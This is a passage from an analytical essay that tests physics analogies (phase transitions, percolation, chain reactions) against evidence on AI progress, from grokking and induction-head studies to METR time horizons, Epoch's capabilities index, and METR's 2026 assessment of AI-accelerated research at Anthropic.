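These values are for an infinitely large graph. In a finite graph at c = 1, the largest cluster contains roughly n^(−1/3) of the points, which is 10% of a thousand, 1% of a million and 0.1% of a billion. The range of c over which the corner looks rounded shrinks at the same rate. Physicists call this regular dependence on size finite-size scaling, and it allows a stricter test. Multiplying both S and c − 1 by n^(1/3) makes the curves for large graphs of every size fall onto a single curve near the threshold. This data collapse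 is unlikely to happen by accident because one exponent has to work for all the sizes.

The right-hand column of the table shows a peak in fluctuations, which is another sign of a transition. Near c = 1, a single extra link can join two clusters of hundreds of points, so small chance differences have large effects. Iron is similarly sensitive near its critical temperature, where a weak outside magnet can change its magnetisation a lot.

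The random graph has a continuous transition. Freezing is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps and the two phases can coexist, like ice floating in water. First-order transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the change happens at a different point depending on the direction of approach. Clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but ice does not melt until it warms to 0 °C.

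The threshold at c = 1 is also the critical point of a chain reaction. Exploring a cluster means starting at one point, following its links to its neighbours, and then following theirs. Each point leads on average to c new ones, so c corresponds to the multiplication factor k. Below the threshold, the average cluster size is 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c), the same sum that gives the output of a subcritical pile. The equation for S also applies to chain reactions. If each event sets off a random number of others, with mean k and the same distribution as the links, S is the probability that a chain started by one event never dies out, which is only 18% at k = 1.1.

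The two families of analogy share some mathematics, but evidence for one does not support the other. The giant cluster stops growing when it runs out of points, and the equation doesn't specify how long a step takes. Even if skills inside a network formed the way clusters do, that would be no evidence about whether AI research can sustain itself.

### Grokking

Grokking is the most closely studied candidate for a phase transition in neural networks. In grokking, a small network memorizes its training examples, fails on new examples for a long time, and then fairly quickly starts to get them right.

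*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined this in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models. The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did well on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

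Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network did the sums. It placed the numbers on a circle and added them by rotation, using five "key frequencies", or rates of rotation. Deleting these five reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the other frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers could therefore track the general method and the memorised answers separately during training. Both measures changed steadily well before accuracy on new pairs rose. The sudden rise came last, while weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks a network's parameters, was removing the memorised answers.

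Whether the change looks abrupt thus depends on the choice of order parameter. Accuracy on new pairs rises late and steeply, while the structure that produces it builds up gradually beforehand. This gradual buildup doesn't rule out a phase transition, because the underlying quantities in iron also change smoothly. But steep accuracy curves from networks of one size can't establish that a phase transition occurred.

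These curves also run along training time, which an experimenter can't hold fixed while the system settles, as they can with the temperature of iron. The time at which a network suddenly changes is therefore not a transition point in the physicist's sense, just as the moment when a flask of supercooled water freezes is not its freezing point.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, designed a test that avoids this difficulty. Their control parameter was the share of all pairs that the network trained on, and their system size was the number of hours on the clock, p, always a prime. Their order parameter, measured at the end of training, compared the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. It is large when the activity is concentrated in a few patterns.

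The first set of runs covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, and the second covered six primes up to 397, with training shares closely spaced around the suspected threshold. Each combination had 50 runs with different random seeds, for a total of 9,800 on addition alone. As the prime p increased, the order parameter rose visibly more steeply. Bi and colleagues also computed U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where m is the order parameter and angle brackets denote averages over runs. At a critical point, U should be the same for every system size, so the curves for different primes should cross there.

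| Test | First set of runs | Second set, near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training share at which the curves for different primes cross | 0.390, with a spread of 0.057 | 0.418, with a spread of 0.019 |
| Support for a fluctuation peak that keeps growing with p, over one that levels off (a difference above 10 is strong) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest value of U, extrapolated to infinite p (a clearly negative value suggests a first-order transition) | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

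This is the best evidence so far that a neural network can pass a physicist's test for a phase transition, since the change sharpens, the curves cross near a common point and the fluctuations grow. Other criteria remain unmet. The negative U in the second set suggests a first-order transition, but such a transition should split the runs near the threshold into two groups, and no split appeared. Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open and regard their attempts at data collapse as unreliable.

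There are other reasons for caution. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and the rival hypothesis was a single simple curve that levels off. The estimated crossing point also moved by 0.028 when larger primes were added, more than the spread of the second estimate. Most importantly for AI forecasts, the network stayed the same size while the task grew, so the result doesn't show what happens as models get bigger.

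*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports grokking in networks of 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters, with weight decay strength as the control parameter. This design is suitable because an experimenter can set weight decay and network size separately. However, the paper tested only three strengths across the three sizes, with ten runs for each combination, which it describes as insufficient for a full data collapse.

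*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) does report a collapse. It measures the size of "avalanches", or bursts, in the gradients, which training uses to adjust each parameter. The largest avalanches grow almost in proportion to system size, and the distributions for different system sizes collapse after rescaling. But the analysis pools 500 epochs on either side of grokking, and the exponent differs between the two sides. The collapse therefore comes from averaging two regimes, whereas a critical point should have one exponent of its own.

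*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the most from physics. It uses the renormalisation group, the theory that explains why data collapse occurs. A physicist merges neighbouring atoms into blocks, works out how the blocks affect one another, and calculates the transition's exponents from how the interactions change with merging. A network's neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues lined them up by how strongly each pair interacts and merged adjacent ones. In an ensemble of 30 networks of 500 neurons each, the exponents from this procedure came within 1–10% of those they measured directly.

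That agreement is striking, but the analogy is loose elsewhere. Their order parameter is the total squared size of the network's weights, which, as they point out, is well above zero on both sides of the transition. Training time takes the place of temperature as their control parameter. Merging neighbours also makes most sense when neighbours interact much more strongly than distant pairs, but here the closest pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest.

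### Induction heads and the first words

Grokking requires training a network on the same examples many times. Language models train mostly on new text. Their best-known sudden change is the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that find what to copy in the repeated-sequence tasks of Baherwani and of Howe.

Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises measurements on 34 transformers. All those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The amount by which earlier text reduced their loss rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Earlier text therefore raised the probability they gave the correct next token by an average factor of at most 1.16 before the change and about 1.5 after it.

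The change happened in models of many sizes and coincided with a new internal structure, so it was not just an artifact of one benchmark. But the measured gain was much the same at every size, with no sign of the sharpening in larger models that physicists look for. The order parameter was also above zero before the change, and the horizontal axis is again training time.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a simplified version, in which transformers learn to predict random sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. They first treat all symbols as equally likely, then use how often each symbol has appeared, and then switch rapidly to the correct method, which uses pairs of symbols. The simpler methods seem to delay this switch. This resembles supercooled water, which stays liquid although ice would be more stable, but a delay alone doesn't prove a first-order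 transition.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an even earlier change, the point at which a model starts to form words. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare to write one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of the generated text shifted together, although the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

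They also split the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. If correct words appeared independently at random, the variance of these counts would equal their mean. After the shift, the variance was smaller than the mean, so correct words were spread more evenly than they would be at random.

Hong and Hong present these continuous statistics as an answer to the argument that harsh scoring creates jumps, but the answer is incomplete. By default, their model always wrote its most probable next character, which is also an all-or-nothing rule. If the probability of the right character rises from just below that of a wrong one to just above it, the text changes completely. They also trained models of only one size, so they could not test for sharpening or collapse.

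The only evidence for hysteresis, the most distinctive mark of a first-order transition, is second-hand. In reviewing earlier work, Hong and Hong credit Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel with finding it in simulations of a two-layer network. To test for it in a larger model, researchers could train the model past the transition, slowly reverse the control parameter, and check whether the ability disappears at a different value from the one at which it appeared.

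### Skills that link up like clusters

Some researchers think the random graph describes how neural networks generalise. As links accumulate in such a graph, a giant cluster forms, which physicists call percolation. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-style model on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity could only have properties from its own class.

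Suppose the training text mentions a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks. It never mentions a stoic lawyer, but a path leads from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic". Lubana and colleagues proposed that the model can treat a new pairing as valid when the links in its training text connect the two words. Once a giant cluster forms, a large share of all valid pairings is connected in this way, including many that are absent from the training text.

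The threshold comes from the same branching argument as before. If there are E entities and K properties, and each possible link is present with probability p, an entity leads to pK properties and each property leads back to pE entities. A round trip multiplies the number of points reached by p²EK, which equals 1 when p = 1/√(EK). Since there are EK possible links, the critical number of links is √(EK), or about 4,000 for this language. Links build up during training, so the model should start to generalise after an amount of training proportional to √K, which means that four times as many properties should require twice as much training.

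As predicted, when Lubana and colleagues divided training time by √K, the onset of generalisation lined up for languages with different numbers of properties. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a single curve, because they derived the exponent from the structure of the task before comparing it with the data. They also used sensible order parameters, which measured whether the model's sentences obeyed the grammar and paired entities with permitted properties.

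A related skill, putting scrambled sentences back in order, did not fit the pattern. Its onset scaled as K^1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their data collapse also concerns only where the change begins. In percolation, the transition should sharpen as the system grows, but the learning curves kept much the same shape as the number of properties grew.

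### One curve for many abilities?

These experiments use toy tasks, but *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a paper presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes a broader claim about large language models. It treats each ability as an S-shaped curve with a threshold and a sharpness. Across 12 abilities, the S-shape held in 47 of 48 comparisons. Data complexity accounted for 89% of the variation in thresholds, and training dynamics for 76% of the variation in sharpness. Curves from different architectures collapsed onto a single curve, which explained 94% of the variance, and the predictions were four times as accurate as those of a power law.

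The forecasts would be useful if they prove accurate, whatever the physics, but the results are weak evidence of phase transitions. Any score that rises from a floor to a ceiling will look roughly S-shaped, including the probability of getting 30 tokens right when the model improves steadily at each one. Bi and colleagues describe fitting such a curve and declaring a transition as "necessary but far from sufficient" by the standards of physics.

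The collapse has a similar weakness. All S-curves of the standard form coincide if each is shifted by its own threshold and stretched by its own sharpness, whatever process produced them. A collapse in physics allows much less freedom because system size must determine the stretching through a shared exponent. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* also links sharpness to training dynamics, whereas a phase transition is defined by sharpness that increases with system size.

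### Is model scale anything like temperature?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the comparison itself. A physical phase transition typically has a single number, such as temperature, as its control parameter. Charts of language models also use a single axis, "scale", but it stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of human writing, or both. A larger model has usually also been trained on more text, which contains much of the structure the model later displays, whereas iron atoms align without being given examples of alignment.

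Krakauer and colleagues add that a jump in test scores is weak evidence that a network has reorganised internally. A computer program may fail until its last line is in place and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. For them, emergence requires a simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, with or without a jump. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He says nobody has established that discontinuities are either necessary or sufficient for such novelty.

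The objection about scale can be partly answered, because physical systems also have many properties that matter, and physicists hold all but one of them fixed. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the pressure is lower, so its boiling points form a line on a chart of temperature and pressure. The grokking experiments do the same when they vary only the share of data used for training or the weight decay. For language models, Du and colleagues found that scores depend on pretraining loss regardless of model size, which suggests that one number can sometimes stand in for many. But that held for a single training recipe, and Snell and colleagues found that the threshold moves when the training text changes.

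A harder problem is that when researchers plot an ability against model size, size is both the control parameter and the measure of how big the system is. They therefore can't do the central test, which requires enlarging the system while holding the control parameter fixed. The random graph allows this test because the number of points and the average number of links are separate quantities, so we can enlarge the graph at a fixed c and see whether the corner sharpens.

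The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' finding that networks differing only in their random seeds fell into two groups. Two distinct outcomes under identical conditions look like the coexistence of phases in a first-order transition. A physicist would ask whether the range of conditions that allows both outcomes narrows as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues varied the size itself, and the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as size increased.

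A better test of large models needs a second quantity that researchers can adjust freely. Seidler and Abel used noise in the data, which keeps the control parameter separate from the system size, as the physics requires. As they added noise, performance fell from good to zero, and the width of this transition followed a power law in model size. However, this tests when a finished model breaks down rather than when a growing model acquires an ability.

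### Would there be any warning?

Continuous transitions give warning in principle. In the random graph, the average cluster grows from 2 points to 10 and then 100 as c approaches 1, before any giant cluster exists. Plotting one divided by the average cluster size against c gives a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold, like the 1/M plot that reactor operators use. First-order transitions can give less warning. For example, supercooled water can look like ordinary cold water until it freezes.

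The evidence that neural networks give warning before a sudden change is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' ensemble, the variation between runs peaked at epoch 118, while accuracy on new examples rose fastest at epoch 145 and no run reached 99% until epoch 170, so a researcher tracking the variation would have had some warning. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compared 1,000 seeds using a different signal, based on gradient avalanches. That signal peaked within 10 epochs of grokking, so it helps date the change but gives little advance warning.

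Nanda and colleagues' internal measures gave earlier warning, because they showed the general method forming while accuracy on new pairs was still low. But like Howe's forecasts, these measures depend on knowing the parts of a skill in advance, and Nanda and colleagues identified those parts only by reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the skill.

Warnings based on fluctuations don't require that knowledge, but they require many training runs. Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks to see the fluctuations, whereas a developer normally trains its largest model only once. It could train many copies of a small model and look for growing variation between them, but the warning would apply to a larger model only if researchers knew how the threshold changes with size. Lubana and colleagues could predict this change for one skill in an invented language, but their theory gave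 the wrong exponent for another skill in the same language.

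## Has the pace of AI progress jumped or sped up?

Skills can appear at different times while AI as a whole improves smoothly, so the analogies also need to be tested against broad measures of capability over several years. On such a measure, "faster progress" can mean that the score jumps once and then rises at the old pace, that it switches to a faster but steady pace, or that its pace keeps increasing. The table shows an imaginary score that had been gaining 10 points a year and stood at 100 when the change happened.

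| Time since the change | Old trend continues | One jump of 5 points | Slope doubles once | Slope doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 months | 105 | 110 | 110 | 106 |
| 1 year | 110 | 115 | 120 | 114 |
| 2 years | 120 | 125 | 140 | 143 |

After six months, a jump and a doubled slope give the same score. After a year, the jump is hard to distinguish from a slope that doubles annually. Real scores are noisy and only a few leading models come out each year, so it can take a long time to tell which pattern is occurring.

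A phase transition would produce a jump or a short burst of growth. The effect of a chain reaction would depend on the feedback gain. If the gain rose from 0 to 0.5 and stayed there, the slope would double once, as in a subcritical pile, provided outside effort continued as before. A slope that keeps rising would fit a gain that is still growing or already above 1. But faster growth in staff or computing power could also steepen the slope, so we can't identify the cause from the shape of the curve alone.

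### How the two main yardsticks work

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

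log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. With β fixed, each equal step up in α multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent works on them, and an agent usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning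 and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, because any single one is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α equal to 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% if it is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Because different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the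 same one. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### A break around 2024

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged task suite that METR released in January 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months.

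These doubling times are less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate stays the same if an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount. It would change if the error grew with task length, as it might if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

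Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) formally tested whether the pace of progress had changed. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked their predictions against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Three of the four measures had clearly sped up: ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

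So the record contains both a jump and a steeper slope. Several curves that keep bending upwards also predicted individual measures well, and Epoch could not determine the precise form of growth. METR's earlier comparison favoured an exponential over a hyperbola for time horizons, but it covered only models released up to March 2025.

The fourth measure, based on programming tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. There is also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could have gone undetected. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

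The timing of the break suggests an ordinary cause, that people had found a new way to improve models. Over a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models write out their reasoning at greater length. A discovery like this can raise both capability and its rate of growth without training compute reaching a critical amount and without AI doing the research.

### The shape of growth depends on the unit

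On METR's chart, AI improves exponentially, while on Epoch's it follows a fairly straight line. Chess ratings show how both can be accurate. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves, and ignore draws:

| Years | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
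|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the share of games won levels off.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that measures of AI have the same ambiguity. A model's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the share of METR's tasks it completes, and each extra 6% roughly doubles it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it. Counted in doublings, the update added 1.3, while the progress from GPT-4 (about four minutes) to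 Opus 4.5 added 6.2.

The essay suggests that the exponential may reflect how long tasks take people, since that time seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. It also allows the opposite view, that time is the real measure of capability, and minutes do seem a sensible unit for an employer who pays by the hour. But exponential growth on one chart is weak evidence for a chain reaction when the same growth is a straight line in an equally reasonable unit.

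A sudden break is harder to explain away by changing units, because a smooth conversion, such as from ratings to odds, can bend a line gradually but can't create a jump or a sharp corner. However, the measure of progress may itself have a corner. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises roughly in line with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, which is also when the trend steepened. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

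The essay on the missing y-axis finds another possible corner where METR joined two sets of tasks. Roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the rest need many steps in a row. Small gains in reliability per step become large gains on long tasks, as in the earlier example of 30-token answers, so steady improvement could look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. Oddly, the join also means that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

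ECI may have a similar fault. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were trained for. The two measures could therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real break. This explanation is far from conclusive, according to the essay. To explain away the faster growth after 2024, the distortion would have to account for most of a two- to threefold change.

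### Claude Mythos Preview

A second possible break came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the early evidence. On Anthropic's version of ECI, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend, but a reader replied that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's data and so were not independent of Anthropic's result.

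Todd offered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on ECI. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Models might have learned general skills that carry over to much longer tasks, or AI might have greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. He thought the first two were more plausible. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, but did not give details.

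METR's tasks were too easy for its time horizon estimates to help settle the question. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, two months of ordinary progress would have given Mythos a horizon of about 17 hours, and a jump equal to six months of progress would have given it about 34. Both figures are above 16 hours, so the result is consistent with either an unbroken trend or a large jump.

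Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope also depended heavily on the assumed date of the break. Growth on its index was 1.86 times the earlier rate if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6. The later date leaves very few data points after the break, so one high score has a large effect on the estimated slope.

The record now includes more models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Once Anthropic's unreleased models are added, he argues, a jump alone no longer fits, because the slope has also steepened. dprkay (2026) replots the same scores in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The ratio rises to 1.69 if the fit allows ten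 weeks for Mythos to start affecting research. These are informal fits to few points, but they show that a jump and a lasting speed-up may both have happened, and that fitting the data without a jump would make the later slope look steeper than it is.

### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

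METR's main measurement comes from Anthropic's internal index. It compares growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
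| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 plausible |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The comparison starts in March 2024, so this speed-up is in addition to most of the speed-up that Epoch linked to reasoning models. The overall judgement covers only tasks where success is clearly defined.

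The doubling is a finding about Anthropic alone, and the figure for all developers is lower, so the doubling may not apply to AI as a whole. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Todd had already noted that Anthropic was behind on ECI and might be catching up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger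 part in late 2025, near the start of the period. METR's guess is consistent with feedback from AI to AI research, but the pace would also double once if the gain rose to a fixed value below the threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's statement that it saw none strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

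The redactions make the attribution to AI harder to check than the change in pace. People such as dprkay can try other trend lines on the published scores, although only Anthropic can verify the scores of unreleased models. To check the 80% figure, readers would need to compare AI's contribution with the alternatives, some of which are redacted. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation appears in the report only as a "redacted non-AI factor". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. The attribution is therefore an informed judgement by outsiders with unusual access, not an experimental result.

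The public wording of Anthropic's reports has also been an imperfect guide to its private estimates. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In this account, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

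### Harder to measure

Measurements of AI capability get less precise as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's task suite was nearly saturated by March 2026, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more likely than those of shorter tasks to be estimated rather than measured. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate. Measuring human times on longer tasks would mean paying several professionals to spend days or weeks on each task, and some of those professionals would fail.

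Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence on public models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

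Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a known bug. A doubled pace on well-specified work might therefore overstate how quickly AI is improving at research as a whole. Judgement is also hard to score, and a few such tasks are not enough to establish a separate trend.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI with company records of the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of this size would change the trend's level but not its growth rate. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would mean slower growth on real work than on benchmarks. This finding covers only a few months at one company, but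 evidence of this kind could show whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks with checkable answers.

### How rare are large jumps?

Other technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, published a survey of nearly forty technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, arrived at once. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the discovery in 1987 of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Another 53 were smaller or less certain. The researchers looked for trends where people suspected a jump, so a technology chosen at random would probably show fewer.

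Mythos was a very small jump on this scale. It brought six months of progress in two, and that four-month gain is hundreds of times shorter than a century. No change in ECI or time horizons since 2023 resembles the move from chemical to nuclear explosives.

But the comparison partly reflects how fast AI was already improving. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A model could have a horizon a thousand times as long as its predecessor's and still be only a little over three years ahead of the trend. The absence of a jump worth a century of progress is therefore little reassurance about smaller jumps, which could still matter a great deal. Because the survey counted sudden changes in level, it is also a poor guide to how often a technology's pace doubles and stays there, which METR thinks may have happened at Anthropic.

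## How fast do algorithms improve, and does the improvement come in bursts?

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or with better methods, which include new network designs, better training settings and better training text. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gain from better methods. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same score with half the compute.

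AI systems that help with AI research would affect capability growth largely by speeding up algorithmic improvement, because they can improve training methods much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Steady, small gains would fit analogies to smooth feedback, as in a chain reaction, while a few large steps, or gains that exist only above a certain scale, would fit analogies to thresholds.

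Suppose the compute needed for a certain score falls threefold a year for three years:

| Years passed | Compute needed for the score (10²² operations) | Efficiency relative to the start | Effective compute of an unchanged budget (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 729 |

After three years, a developer can reach the old score with 1/27 of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much. If the developer's compute also grows fourfold a year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The last column assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute on large and small models, which is often untrue.

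### Estimates from the record

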